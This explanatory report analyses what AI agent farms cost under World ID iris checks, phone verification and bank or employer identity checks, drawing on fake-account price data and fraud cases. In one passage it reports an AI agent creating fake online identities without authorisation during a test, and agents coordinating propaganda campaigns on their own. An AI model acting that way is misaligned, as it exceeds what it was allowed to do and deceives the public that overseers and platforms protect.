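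## World ID and AgentKit: tying agents to one iris-scanned person

Airdrop investigators look for farms after the wallets exist. Proof of personhood aims to limit each person to one registration without anyone needing to know their name, which would leave investigators much less to do. The largest such system is World ID, which belongs to World, a project co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI and known until 2024 as Worldcoin. In March 2026 World began letting people use their World IDs to vouch for AI agents.

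### From an iris to a proof

To get a full World ID, a person installs an app and visits an Orb, a metal sphere with cameras. The Orb photographs the face and eyes, checks that they belong to a live person, and turns the pattern of each iris into an iris code, a long string of ones and zeros.

World then has to check whether the same person has registered before. TACEO's *MPC for iris code uniqueness* explains that the system compares each new scan with those of everyone already registered. Two scans of one eye are never identical, so the system counts how many digits differ between their iris codes and treats a low enough count as a match. The scans have to be extremely accurate because there are so many comparisons. If strangers' codes matched by chance once in a billion comparisons, someone joining a system of 18 million people would have a 1.8% chance of being wrongly refused. If they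 matched once in a trillion, the chance would be about one in 55,000.

A database of iris codes would be worth stealing, so World splits the data among three outside organisations, according to its own description in Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*. In the simplest version, a computer might split the number 7 into 52, 81 and −126, which add up to 7, and give one piece to each organisation. No single piece reveals the 7, but the organisations can do arithmetic on their pieces and combine only the answers. This lets them check whether two codes match without seeing either code, provided they don't pool their pieces. Forrester notes that privacy advocates still find the rules on using the data unclear.

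If the newcomer hasn't registered before, the system adds an entry to a list of verified people. The user keeps the secret key that matches the entry, and ordinary logins don't require another iris scan.

Suppose Lena wants a free trial that a website offers once per person. The site needs to check that her phone holds a key matching an entry on the list, but not which entry. Her phone sends the site a zero-knowledge proof, the result of a calculation that only comes out right with such a key. The site can check the result but can't use it to work out the key or the entry.

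On its own, the proof would let Lena claim the trial 50 times, because the site couldn't tell that all 50 proofs came from her. Her phone therefore also has to send a nullifier:

nullifier = *H*(secret key, site and action).

*H* is a hash function, a calculation that always gives the same output for the same inputs and nobody can practically reverse. WorldDAO's *Worldcoin protocol* explains that one person always produces the same nullifier in one context and a different one in another. The site can refuse Lena's second claim because it already has her nullifier on record. But nullifiers, like the pairwise identifiers from the August workshop, don't let two services match their records on her.

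A company that accepts World ID may not require an iris scan. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) describes three levels of check, and each company chooses which to require: a selfie, a government identity document or the Orb. World still required an Orb for its "Proof of Human" when it released a new World ID app in more than 150 countries in October, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026).

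### Many agents, one allowance

AgentKit, which World released as a beta in March 2026, lets one verified person delegate their World ID to many agents. World had by then verified nearly 18 million people in more than 160 countries, according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*. Unchained reports that World widened access in June to users of several popular agents, including Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw, the program behind many Moltbook accounts.

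According to Browserbase, which rents out web browsers for agents to use, the operator verifies at an Orb and then registers the agent's cryptocurrency wallet in AgentBook, a register on World's own blockchain. Exa's *What is AgentKit?* explains how a service uses that entry. Exa sells web searches to agents and gives verified people some for free.

1. Lena's agent asks for a search without an account. Exa replies with a price and a fresh message for the agent to sign.
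2. The agent signs the message with its wallet's key.
3. Exa checks the signature and looks up the wallet in AgentBook, which returns an anonymous identifier for the person who registered it.
4. Exa checks how many free searches that person's agents have used this month. If the total is below 100, the search is free.

Lena gets 100 free searches a month whether she runs one agent or 200, plus a separate allowance for fetching page contents. Moltbook had no comparable way to count the people behind its 1.5 million agents. A World engineer says in DefiLlama's *World Foundation Research Engineer on Agentic Coding and proof-of-human* that Moltbook's bot networks influenced AgentKit's design. The engineer also argues that charging agents isn't enough when something is scarce, because an agent with money can buy every concert ticket, while a limit per person leaves some for others.

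World tested a limit of this kind by giving 500 hats to verified people whose agents found the online shop and completed the order. Unchained reports that buyers in four countries claimed all 500, and that extra agents didn't entitle anyone to extra hats. This is good evidence that the limit works against someone who makes more agents, but weak evidence about farms, since few operators would pay for more identities to get a promotional hat.

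The limit also covers only what a service reserves for verified people. Unregistered agents can still pay to use Exa, so a farm with money doesn't need a World ID there. Charging unregistered agents works for a company that sells searches, but not for a public consultation, which can't sell extra votes. Most services also can't turn away everyone without an Orb scan, because only 18 million people, about 0.2% of the world's population, have had one.

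AgentBook seems to lose some of the privacy that nullifiers provide. Exa gets its identifier for Lena from a shared register, so another service that looked up her agents would presumably get the same identifier. The two services could then tell that a shopping agent and a medical agent belong to the same person, though not who she is.

### The case for limits without names

The fullest argument for this approach is *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024), by researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft, several universities and other organisations. Altman's connection to both OpenAI and World is a reason for caution, but the paper explicitly doesn't endorse World ID. It says a credential could be based on a tax number, a passport or vouching by other people, as long as each issuer gives a person at most one credential and nobody can trace its use from one service to another,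 even if the services and the issuer work together.

Adler and colleagues assume that AI can't turn up somewhere in person or break well-designed cryptography. An issuer can use both limits by requiring an in-person step and cryptographically signing the result. They expect the main alternatives to get weaker as AI improves. AI can solve the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out. Software that detects AI-written text doesn't help against agents that only repost what real people wrote. Subscription fees are hardest on poorer users, and a profitable fraud can easily cover them.

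Checking everyone's passport would often collect more information than a service needs. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked for public comments on repealing its net neutrality rules and received nearly 18 million generated by bots. If the FCC had accepted only one comment per credential, whoever ran the bots would have needed nearly 18 million credentials, and honest people could still have commented without giving their names.

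Adler and colleagues also describe a trick much like an agent farm. A buyer at an online auction sends several agents to make very low offers, so that the seller thinks the item is worth less than it is. The agents may admit to being AI, because the deception is that they seem to represent different people. A credential showing that they all represent the same principal would expose the trick without the seller needing to know the buyer's name.

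They expect this to work even if verification is voluntary, because honest people have a reason to verify their agents, which makes unverified agents look suspicious. But that assumes honest people can easily get a credential. Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication, but some aren’t buying it* lists Spain, Germany, Brazil, Hong Kong, Portugal, Kenya and South Korea among the places where World has faced bans or regulatory enforcement. If Lena lived in Madrid, a shop could infer very little about her honesty from her agent's lack of a World ID.

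A single worldwide issuer could decide who takes part in much of online life, so Adler and colleagues want several. Having several loosens the limit on accounts per person. If a site accepts *i* issuers and allows *a* accounts per credential, one person can have *i* × *a* accounts. With three issuers and one account each, Lena could appear as three people, which is a nuisance but far better than a thousand. Services would also have to trust every issuer, since a dishonest one could give credentials to people who don't exist. Adler and colleagues recommend outside audits, and note that it is hard to verify that a scanning device has no backdoor.

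### The trade in verified accounts

A person limited to one credential can still sell it. In 2023, press reports put the price of a verified scan at about $30. The Conversation's *Worldcoin is scanning eyeballs to build a global ID and finance system* describes allegations that speculators had persuaded people in Cambodia and Kenya to sign up and then sell their World IDs. World acknowledged several hundred cases in which someone was paid to sign up for a World ID that went to another person's phone.

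In Singapore in 2024, police arrested people suspected of buying and selling accounts for about $45 each. They were investigating possible breaches of the law on payment services, so the authorities could pursue the dealers without first showing what anyone had done with the accounts.

*Sam Altman's Crypto Project Worldcoin In Hot Water* (Basu, 2026) reported on 28 April that ZachXBT, a cryptocurrency investigator, had accused World of enabling a black market in verified accounts. According to Traders Union's *ZachXBT compares Worldcoin model to FTX tactics*, the evidence was a screenshot of accounts on sale for as little as $0.50, the lowest price cited here. The screenshot doesn't prove that anyone bought a working account, or that the accounts had passed an iris scan rather than just a selfie check.

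These prices don't show that accounts have become cheaper, because they come from different markets and the earlier sales often included World's free cryptocurrency tokens, which buyers may have wanted more than the identity. A farm buying 500 accounts to claim all 500 hats would pay $22,500 at the Singapore price but only $250 at the alleged one.

Adler and colleagues predicted that limits would make bought credentials expensive, because fewer would be available and people would be reluctant to sell the only one they had. But someone who never visits a site that uses World ID loses nothing by selling theirs for $30. If more services began to require a World ID, sellers would want more money, but farms would also be willing to pay more.

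### What new scans and face checks can stop

World first responded to the trade in World IDs by letting people recover them. A person who has sold or lost a World ID can return to an Orb, prove with a new scan that it was theirs, and disable the old copy. This makes buying an account risky, since the seller can take it back and sell it again, and should lower what buyers will pay. But recovery only stops a farm if sellers return to an Orb, and a person who got $30 for an ID they never used has little reason to do so.

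The second answer was Face Auth, which World began piloting on 19 September 2024 to combat sales and thefts, according to Haig in *Worldcoin Pilots 'Face Auth' Account Verification To Prevent Fraud*. The user takes a selfie, and the app compares it with the picture the Orb took at sign-up. The whole comparison happens on the user's phone, according to a World press release in The Manila Times (2024). A buyer in another country should fail this check. This makes it a better defence than recovery, which depends on the seller changing their mind.

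The selfie check works only when a service asks for it. WorldDAO's *World ID implementing PoP at scale* explains that each service chooses how to confirm that the rightful owner is present, and that stricter methods are less convenient for users. Someone who sells their World ID can also stay in touch with the buyer and take the selfie when asked. Adler and colleagues warn of "authentication farms", where people pass the checks and then hand their accounts to AI. People already do similar work, solving CAPTCHAs for bots for a fraction of a cent each. Limiting how many accounts one credential can open doesn't prevent this, but it means each worker can supply only a few accounts.

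Face checks are less useful for agents than for people. A person registers an agent in AgentBook once, and afterwards the agent signs with its own wallet. A selfie taken at registration can confirm that the person was holding the phone that day, but not whose instructions the agent is following a month later. Asking for a new selfie before every task would be safer, but the agent couldn't work while that person was asleep.

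### Unique people with one controller

Tomas, from the Ethereum example, used ten wallets to make his agents praise one another, at a cost of about 24 cents. If the register required a different World ID for each wallet, Tomas, who already has one, would need nine more people. Recruiting them at $45 each would cost $405, which would make little sense when the typical agent on Base whose payments could be traced had earned 70 cents. He might consider paying $4.50 if the price were $0.50 each.

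Proof of personhood can therefore make a farm unprofitable without identifying anybody. But if Tomas does pay, his ten credentials look exactly like those of ten independent reviewers. Scanning everyone again wouldn't expose him, because his nine straw registrants are real people with different irises.

To find him, an investigator would have to trace payments or compare how the agents behave, as the airdrop investigators do. Like pairwise identifiers, separate nullifiers for each site make this harder by hiding some of the evidence that several identities share a controller. World ID does, however, make each extra identity more expensive.

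### Exclusion in place of a name

AgentKit strongly links an agent's actions to its credential, since only the holder of the wallet's key can sign the agent's messages. The next link, from credential to registrant, leads only to an anonymous person, by design. If Anna Berg's agent posted the false report of bedbugs under a World ID, the hotel would know that a unique human had registered the agent, but the proof wouldn't help it sue her. Adler and colleagues accept this, noting that a victim can only sue someone identifiable and that a personhood credential alone doesn't identify its holder.

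An investigator may be able to find the person's name elsewhere. World's hat buyers, for example, presumably gave the shop a delivery address. But a forum that has only a nullifier and a comment has no such record to trace.

As the main sanction, Adler and colleagues propose that a service suspend an owner's credential if their agent causes harm and they don't put it right. The owner then can't simply return with a new agent. *zkagent*, the developer hamr0's unbuilt plan for a similar system based on passports, would let a website ban one anonymous tag and every agent behind it. The ban would last because "there is no second passport to re-register with". But many people do have a second passport, and everyone eventually renews the first, so the system would need to recognise the same person behind different documents, a problem that iris scans avoid.

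How much a ban deters someone depends on what they lose. Suppose Lena's agent sells her prints on a marketplace, and she expects to make $300 from it over the next year. A scam that would earn her $200 isn't worth a permanent ban. A farm that can replace the identity for $45 makes $155 from the same scam, and the straw registrant who is banned may never have planned to use the marketplace. Bans therefore work best against people who want to keep using a service under their own credential, and those people were probably the least likely to cause trouble.

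A ban also has to hold after the banned person changes keys. If recovery simply gave Lena a new secret key, her nullifiers would change and every site would treat her as a new person. Adler and colleagues warn that when people can easily replace a credential, it is harder to limit them to one. Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations* reports that in April 2026 World moved from credentials tied to a device to accounts that let people change keys and recover access. Separating the account from the key should let people replace a lost key without clearing their record.

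Lasting bans that apply across services would be more effective, but also more dangerous. With separate nullifiers, Lena can be banned from one marketplace and join another the same day. If services shared bans through AgentBook's identifier, she could lose access to all of them because of one mistake. Her agent might have been hijacked by a prompt injection attack, and she couldn't register again because her irises are already enrolled. A shared blacklist would therefore need appeals and time limits, which would also help some farms get back in.

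A ban from a service may be a reasonable penalty for taking two free trials or posting spam, where each offence does little harm and the service mainly wants it to stop. But even a perfectly enforced ban is a poor remedy when an agent steals $50,000 from a pensioner. The theft could be worth far more to the thief than any account, and the pensioner would still need someone to repay the money.

Combining proof of personhood with a named account would fill part of this gap. Singal (2026), in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*, reports that World launched tools for banks in October 2026 that include liveness checks and verification of AI agents. A bank already has its customer's legal name, so it doesn't have to rely on excluding the customer if their agent commits fraud. World ID could add evidence that a living person approved a transaction, but a straw registrant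 can supply both a bank account and an iris scan.

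## Phone-number checks and the market for fake accounts

Most large websites ask new users for a phone number, then text it a one-time code that the user has to enter. This shows that somebody can receive texts at that number, but usually doesn't reveal their name. The check is still useful because phone numbers are scarcer than email addresses. A program can make up a thousand email addresses in seconds, but a phone company has to supply each phone number, usually for money.

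To prevent abuse, Google limits how many accounts people can create with each phone number, according to its help page *Verify your account*. In the formula for a farm's daily bill, the phone check therefore sets both a price *p* for each identity and a cap *k* on how many agents can share it.

Phone numbers are also the closest precedent for registering agents. Many governments require phone companies to record who buys each SIM card. The person on record may not be the one using the card, and the same would be true of an agent register.

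### Who sells fake accounts

Mobile companies and wholesalers supply SIM cards. Other firms supply virtual numbers, which businesses can legitimately buy by the thousand to text their customers. SIM farms load the cards into SIM boxes, machines that hold many cards. A seller then rents out a number for just long enough to receive one verification code. Account sellers use these codes to open accounts in bulk, then sell the accounts to scammers, political campaigns and people who want to look popular.

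One firm often does several of these jobs. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, the larger sellers take bulk orders and offer customer support, while small ones resell accounts or create them by hand. *Black market social media manipulation*, an earlier study by NATO StratCom COE, a research centre in Riga, found that the industry operated surprisingly openly.

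A verification can cost much less than the SIM card behind it, because a seller can use one card on hundreds of platforms. Suppose a card costs $5. If the seller charges $1 for a Telegram code, $1 for a WhatsApp code and ten cents each for codes from 50 smaller platforms, the card brings in $7. The companies running the platforms don't compare records, so they can't tell how heavily the seller is using the card.

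### What a verification costs

The best price data come from the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks daily prices for 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. The platforms include OpenAI, so the market also supplies people who want fake accounts at AI companies. Anton Dek, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues described the index in *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, December 2025).

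The researchers identified 17 sellers and focused on the ten with the most web traffic. They use four at a time to calculate prices and keep others in reserve. COTSI's *Methodology* describes a script that collects each seller's prices and the number of verifications in stock. The average price gives more weight to offers with more stock, so one overpriced phone number hardly affects it.

Between 25 July 2024 and 27 July 2025, a verification cost $4.93 on average with a Japanese number and $3.24 with an Australian one. American numbers cost $0.26, British ones $0.10 and Russian ones $0.08. The University of Cambridge attributes the high Japanese and Australian prices to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo ID. The ID rules can't be the whole explanation, since Russia also requires SIM buyers to identify themselves but had the lowest price of the five.

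Prices also vary by platform. The worldwide average was $0.08 for Meta, $0.10 for X and Instagram, and $0.12 for Amazon, but $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. Telegram and WhatsApp accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, so someone who wants to pass as Japanese there needs a Japanese number. On Facebook, most readers won't notice if a buyer opens an account with a Russian number and uses it to post about an American election. Japan's high prices therefore do little to protect Japanese Facebook users.

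The researchers suggest that platforms label accounts with their country of origin, as X has begun to do. This would give farms a reason to buy the more expensive local numbers. But many of the sellers also offer ways round such labels.

These are asking prices, and some purchases don't work. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and more than 90% with another. If both charged $0.26 and gave no refunds, a working account would cost $1.24 from the first and at most $0.29 from the second. Dek attributes much of the difference to virtual numbers, which platforms have learned to recognise. Even $1.24 is a small sum, and Roozenbeek told The Jerusalem Post that "the costs are absolutely trivial".

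The researchers also looked at prices in the 30 days before 61 national elections. The price of a verification rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, but they found no link with elections for platforms such as Facebook and Instagram. Prices rose only for the apps that show an account's phone number, which fits their explanation that influence campaigns were buying local numbers. Sellers may instead have raised prices because they expected more demand, or the apps may have tightened their checks before voting. A 15% rise adds only about $150 to the cost of 1,000 WhatsApp accounts, which is unlikely to stop a campaign.

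### How prices moved when Google tightened its checks

Google had used market prices to test its defences a decade earlier. For *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse* (2014), Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues followed the trade in phone-verified Google accounts for ten months. They bought 4,695 accounts and examined another 300,000 that Google had disabled for abuse.

The phone check made accounts more expensive. Sellers charged $5 to $8 for 1,000 accounts at some other email services, but $85 to $500 for 1,000 phone-verified Google accounts. All of the first 2,217 accounts the researchers bought worked on delivery, but Google disabled 68% of them within a month.

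During the study, the price of verified Google accounts fell by 30% to 40%. Google still required a phone number for each account, but sellers had found free internet phone numbers. At one point, solving a single website puzzle could lead to 25 verified accounts.

In January 2014 Google blocked the free numbers that sellers were getting in this way. It also allowed only one account per number for other internet numbers and for those from some Indian and Indonesian mobile companies. Prices then returned to their earlier level. In April the researchers bought another 2,478 accounts and found that only 12% used numbers from the internet phone company that had supplied 80% before. Some of the others used internet phone services the researchers hadn't seen before.

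Tightening the check therefore restored the original price but didn't end the trade. It also burdened honest people, since Thomas and colleagues found that most customers of those Indian and Indonesian companies were legitimate.

Verifying an account with an American or British phone number still costs roughly as much as the cheaper Google accounts did in 2014. This is a loose comparison, because verification is only one part of a finished account, but phone numbers do not seem to have become expensive for farms despite a decade of better defences.

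### The SIM farm in Latvia

On 10 October 2025 police shut down one of the suppliers. According to Eurojust's *Decisive action against various online scams in Austria and Latvia* (2025), authorities from Austria, Estonia and Latvia arrested seven suspects and seized 1,200 SIM boxes, 40,000 SIM cards and five servers. The service had supplied phone numbers from more than 80 countries, and people had used it to set up close to 50 million fake accounts.

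That is more than 1,200 accounts for each of the 40,000 cards. TechNadu's *Europol Dismantles Major SIM Box Cybercrime-as-a-Service Network, Five Arrested* reports that police also found hundreds of thousands more cards, so the operators probably used many others over time. If the service had gone through 400,000 cards, each would have opened about 120 accounts. The Record adds that the service had a polished website and looked like a legitimate business.

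In one fraud that used these numbers, criminals sent WhatsApp messages posing as a son or daughter who had a new phone and urgently needed money. Infosecurity Magazine's *Criminal SIM Card Supply Network Busted by Europol* reports that the numbers were registered to people in those 80 countries. If a victim asked the police to trace the number, the phone company's records could therefore lead to a stranger abroad who had sold a SIM card or whose identity had been stolen. The records would not identify the service that rented out the number or the fraudster who sent the message.

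Investigators linked the network to about 3,200 fraud cases, or one for every 15,000 accounts, with losses of around €4.5 million, according to Security Affairs' *SIMCARTEL operation*. Customers presumably used many of the other accounts for spam or fake popularity, which people rarely report to the police. The arrests removed a supplier that many farms could have shared, whereas deleting a fake account only makes one farm buy a replacement.

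### Do SIM registration laws reduce fraud?

The evidence that SIM registration laws reduce phone fraud is poor, although they should reduce it if registering phones makes people accountable. GSMA's *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIM cards* (2016) found "no empirical evidence" that registration directly reduces crime. GSMA represents mobile companies, which have to carry out the checks, so it has a reason to dislike these laws. But *Missed Connections*, a law journal article, found that governments justified the laws on security grounds without offering evidence that they helped.

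The Philippines passed a SIM registration law in October 2022, mainly to stop scam texts. In March 2023 President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. said that text scams had fallen by 93.3% (Relativo, 2023, *'Text scams' sa kabila ng SIM registration law, pinaiimbestigahan sa Senado*). By August Senator Grace Poe was asking for an inquiry because the scams were continuing. The telecoms regulator told the Senate in September that there had been a "sharp increase".

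Both the president and the regulator may have been right, since fraudsters may have needed a few months to find new SIM cards. The cards weren't hard to get. The Star's *'Monkey' ID photo exposes loophole in Philippine SIM card law* (2023) reports that investigators registered a SIM using an identity card with a monkey's photo on it. *SIM registration ‘not silver bullet’ vs text scams* reports that authorities raiding a suspected scam centre found SIM cards registered under false identities.

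A better check would have rejected the monkey, but Daily Tribune (2026) also lists borrowed IDs and "mule registrants" (straw registrants) among the ways round these laws. Poe was also worried about the last link, from controller to sanction. In Manila Bulletin's *Poe wants review of SIM Registration Act*, the senator suggests asking the regulator whether anyone has been charged, because heavy penalties don't deter people if offenders are never caught.

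Mexico repealed its SIM registration law after three years without results, according to Nation's *SIM card listing has not killed crime but privacy*. *From anonymity to accountability*, a blog post by the software vendor Cerillion, reports a 40% rise in extortion over that period. Mexico was in the middle of a drug war, and extortion might have risen even faster without the law, so the increase doesn't prove that the law failed. The Philippine figures have the same weakness, because neither country had a comparable region without the law.

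The Cambridge prices are better evidence that strict rules can at least make fake accounts more expensive, although SIM prices also differ between countries. Russia provides a more direct test. After it banned people from registering accounts for others, sellers stopped offering verifications with Russian numbers in September 2025, but sellers in Russia kept offering numbers from other countries.

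A national law can therefore reduce the supply of that country's phone numbers without reducing the supply of fake accounts. If a platform accepts numbers from every country, a farm can buy them wherever they are cheapest. An agent register would have the same problem if services accepted foreign registrations. Estonia could demand an ID card and limit each person to one agent, but a farm would register its agents in a country that asked for only an email address.

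### What 1,000 agents cost under a phone check and an iris check

A farm's daily bill, as given earlier, is (*n*/*k*) × (*p*/*L*). If a farm has 1,000 agents with one account each, *n* is 1,000 and *k* is 1. The Cambridge index gives the price *p* for phone verification. For iris verification, *p* ranges from the alleged $0.50 in the World ID screenshot to the $45 that dealers in Singapore paid.

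Google's study gives a rough value for *L*, the number of days an identity lasts. If Google removed accounts at a constant rate and 32% were left after 30 days, the average account lasted

*L* = 30 / ln(1/0.32) ≈ 26 days.

Nobody has published a comparable figure for bought World IDs, so the table uses 26 days for both checks and then shows what happens if an identity lasts a year.

| Identity | Price each | First 1,000 | Daily cost if they last 26 days | Daily cost if they last a year |
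|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone, British number | $0.10 | $100 | $4 | $0.27 |
| Phone, American number | $0.26 | $260 | $10 | $0.71 |
| Phone, Japanese number | $4.93 | $4,930 | $190 | $14 |
| Iris, alleged online price | $0.50 | $500 | $19 | $1.37 |
| Iris, Singapore price | $45 | $45,000 | $1,731 | $123 |

The price of a bought World ID makes the biggest difference in the table. An iris check costs a farm 450 times as much as a British phone number at the Singapore price, but only five times as much at the alleged price. The alleged price is also about a tenth of what a Japanese number costs. The case for an iris check over a phone check therefore depends heavily on what a bought World ID costs, which is uncertain.

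A platform can raise a farm's costs by removing fake accounts faster, even though it can't set the price of a British SIM card. If it found them after one day instead of 26, the farm with British numbers would pay $100 a day instead of $4. That is close to the $123 a day it would pay for $45 iris credentials that last a year. Fast moderation with a cheap phone check can therefore cost a farm almost as much as slow moderation with an expensive identity check, without requiring honest users to have their eyes scanned. But moderators who work that quickly will probably remove more real people by mistake.

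An iris check is expensive for a farm only if the service enforces a cap, *k*, on the number of agents per person. If a site that accepted AgentKit checked only that each agent was linked to a human, a farm could run 1,000 agents on a single $45 World ID, less than half the cost of 1,000 British phone verifications.

The table uses asking prices, so a farm that bought from the less reliable seller in the Cambridge test would pay almost five times what the table shows for its phone verifications.

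### What AI changes

For a phone-verified farm, identities were probably never the main expense. COTSI cites tests from 2022 and 2023 in which €10 bought 10,000 likes or 200 comments. A comment cost five cents, 50 times as much as a like, presumably in part because it took more work. At that price, one comment a day from each of 1,000 accounts would cost €50 a day, while the phone verifications would cost about $4. An AI model can write the comments for much less, which reduces the farm's larger expense.

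AI can also make accounts last longer. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, an analysis of posts on X from 2024 to 2026, found that pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts were behaving more like people instead of flooding the site with text. If this doubled an account's life to 52 days, a farm would save about $2 a day with British phone numbers and $865 a day at the Singapore iris price. Avoiding detection is therefore worth more to a farm when identities are expensive, so a registrar that raises its price should expect farms to spend more on it.

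Agents also need less supervision. USC Viterbi's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026) describes a simulated version of X with 50 agents, ten of which were told to promote an invented candidate. The ten coordinated their campaign without human direction, and the results were similar with 500 agents. No real moderators or voters took part, so the simulation can't show whether such a campaign would survive moderation or persuade anyone.

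Agents can also open accounts themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that in a July 2026 test, an AI agent working on a cybersecurity task created fake online identities without authorisation.

### The agent farms of 2026

In September 2026, Frenkel, Tan and Volz of The New York Times reported in *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* that state-backed groups in China and Iran, and private companies in Israel, had used agents to run networks of fake accounts. The best-documented case is IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company founded by former employees of the spyware firm NSO Group, because IntelEye's co-founder confirmed some of the facts.

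Maor Sellek, co-founder of IntelEye, said the company bought 10,000 social media accounts and gave control of them to agents built on DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model that anyone can download. The Jerusalem Post reported that only about 1,000 of the accounts worked. The agents posted comments before Israel's national elections, some supporting Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and some opposing him. Sellek said the work was defensive research into how people could misuse such models, and that the company doesn't run influence campaigns.

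Posting on both sides could have been an experiment or a campaign to stir up arguments. Either way, IntelEye was running an agent farm, because one company controlled about 1,000 accounts that looked independent.

According to *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a reprint of the Times article, a US security official said that the agents had created thousands of accounts themselves. Sellek said instead that IntelEye bought them. The difference matters to platforms because checks at sign-up can stop an agent from opening an account but can't stop a company from buying one that has already passed. IntelEye's experience also shows how much failed purchases can raise the price of a working account. At ten cents each, 10,000 accounts would cost $1,000, or $1 for each of the 1,000 that worked.

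The Iranian campaign seems to have reached more people. Its accounts posed as ordinary Americans in large cities and attracted nearly 80,000 followers in the first half of the year, according to officials and researchers whom the Times did not name. Meta has also reported dozens of fake Iranian accounts that posed as Americans and used AI, according to Skai.gr's *Meta* (2026). Follower counts are weak evidence of influence, and DiResta notes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) that it is still unclear whether such campaigns change public opinion.

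Older kinds of farm can be much larger. In August, X said it had found 200,000 Chinese bot accounts, 200 of which were posting against AI data centres, according to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*. At the index's average price for X, verifying all 200,000 would have cost about $20,000, a small sum for a government.

Chan and colleagues conceded that a scammer could avoid their agent IDs by running a model on private hardware, which anyone can do with DeepSeek. Even without a register of agents, investigators traced the Israeli accounts to two companies and the others to state-backed groups.

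## Bank and employer checks: invented and borrowed identities

Few phone checks ask for a name, but banks and employers are legally required to ask for one and verify it, and they can turn away anybody whose documents look wrong. Their record is therefore a fair guide to the best results an agent register could achieve. Employers are an especially close precedent, because Hadfield models the duty to check an agent's registration on employers' duty to check that a new worker has the right to work.

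### How an invented customer passes a bank's check

Bank staff can verify the details that KYC rules require from a new customer by inspecting a document such as a passport. They can also compare the details with other records, such as a credit bureau's files on borrowers.

Comparing records can fail to catch an invented identity because a credit file mostly contains information that borrowers gave to lenders. Suppose a fraudster invents Owen Hale by combining a made-up name with a child's identification number. Several lenders refuse Owen because he has no credit history, but one eventually gives him a small credit line, which the fraudster repays on time for two years. If a bank later compares Owen's application with his credit file, the two will match because the fraudster is the source of both.

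Biometric Update's *Federal Reserve warns U.S. payments ecosystem of synthetic identity fraud risk* summarises a US Federal Reserve paper describing the same progression. The fraudster keeps applying until a lender says yes, builds a good credit history and then "busts out", or spends all the available credit.

The Federal Reserve's *Synthetic Identity Fraud Definition* (2021) covers combining pieces of personal information to invent a person or organisation for dishonest gain. The definition doesn't mention loans, so it would also fit someone who invented a person named Owen to register ten agents and sell fake reviews.

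A bank would catch Owen at once if it could ask the agency that issued his number whether it matched his name and date of birth. Estonia's agent code would also stop him, because he could not get an ID card without persuading the state that he exists.

### Why nobody knows the losses

Most frauds are discovered because a victim complains. Owen can't complain, and the child whose number he uses might not apply for credit for another ten years. The lender sees a customer who paid reliably and then stopped, as people do when they lose their jobs, so it may write off the debt as an ordinary bad loan without suspecting a crime.

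According to the best-known estimates, which Thomson Reuters reported in 2021, synthetic identities have cost US lenders up to $6 billion and account for 10% to 15% of the debts written off in a typical portfolio of unsecured loans. These industry estimates are rough because anyone producing them has to judge which defaulters were not real people.

Lenders also disagreed about what counted as synthetic identity fraud, so two lenders with identical losses could report very different amounts of it. *Synthetic Identity Fraud Defined* explains that the Federal Reserve brought together 12 fraud experts to write its definition because the industry's competing definitions led to inconsistent reporting. The Federal Reserve also repeats reports that synthetic identity fraud is the fastest-growing financial crime in the United States, but two of the three sources it lists, Experian and GIACT, sell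 fraud checks.

Registrars of AI agents would find it even harder than lenders do to count invented identities. A fraudster who borrows under an invented identity has to default eventually to make money, and the default gives the lender a reason to examine the file. Someone who uses an invented identity to register agents that post comments could pay a small annual fee indefinitely without ever prompting the registrar to investigate.

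### AI-made documents and faces

Checking documents instead of records used to be a good defence, because a convincing fake passport took skill to make. FinCEN (2024), the Treasury unit, warned banks about deepfakes (realistic images, audio, video or text made with AI). Banks had been sending it more reports of customers who appeared to be using them to get past identity checks.

According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2024), those reports indicated that fraudsters were using AI to open accounts cheaply, then using the accounts to move money and run scams. The reports are good evidence that people are attempting this fraud, but not of how often they succeed. Banks report only what they notice, which leaves out the best fakes, and they notice more when regulators tell them what to look for.

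Cheaper forgeries also lower a farm's costs, by an amount that depends on the check. If Owen needs two years of careful repayments and one good forgery, the forgery was probably never the largest cost. But a register that checks a passport once, without any credit history, requires only the forgery, which AI makes cheap.

### Money mules

A money mule, the banking equivalent of a straw registrant, is a real customer who lets someone else move money through their account. Some mules know the money is stolen, while others think they have found a job processing payments from home. In both cases the passport is genuine and the face matches it, so the mule passes the bank's identity check when opening the account, even though someone else controls it in practice.

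A bank can catch a mule only by watching what the account does afterwards, for instance when wages for several people arrive and leave the next day. Even then, there may be little left to recover. When US authorities seized 29 accounts that had laundered wages for North Korea, the accounts held only tens of thousands of dollars in total, an average of less than $3,500 each.

### North Korean workers on American payrolls

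Those wages came from the largest known attempt to defeat employers' identity checks. North Korea is under heavy international sanctions and earns foreign currency by getting its programmers hired abroad, mostly by companies that think they are employing someone else. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) estimates that there are thousands of these workers and that the government takes 85% to 90% of their earnings.

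The worker applies for a remote job under an American's name. The company believes it is hiring the American and posts a laptop to an address in the United States. Someone there keeps the laptop on and connected to the internet, and the worker operates it from China, Russia or elsewhere. A house with many of these laptops is called a "laptop farm". The wages go into an American bank account, and somebody forwards them overseas.

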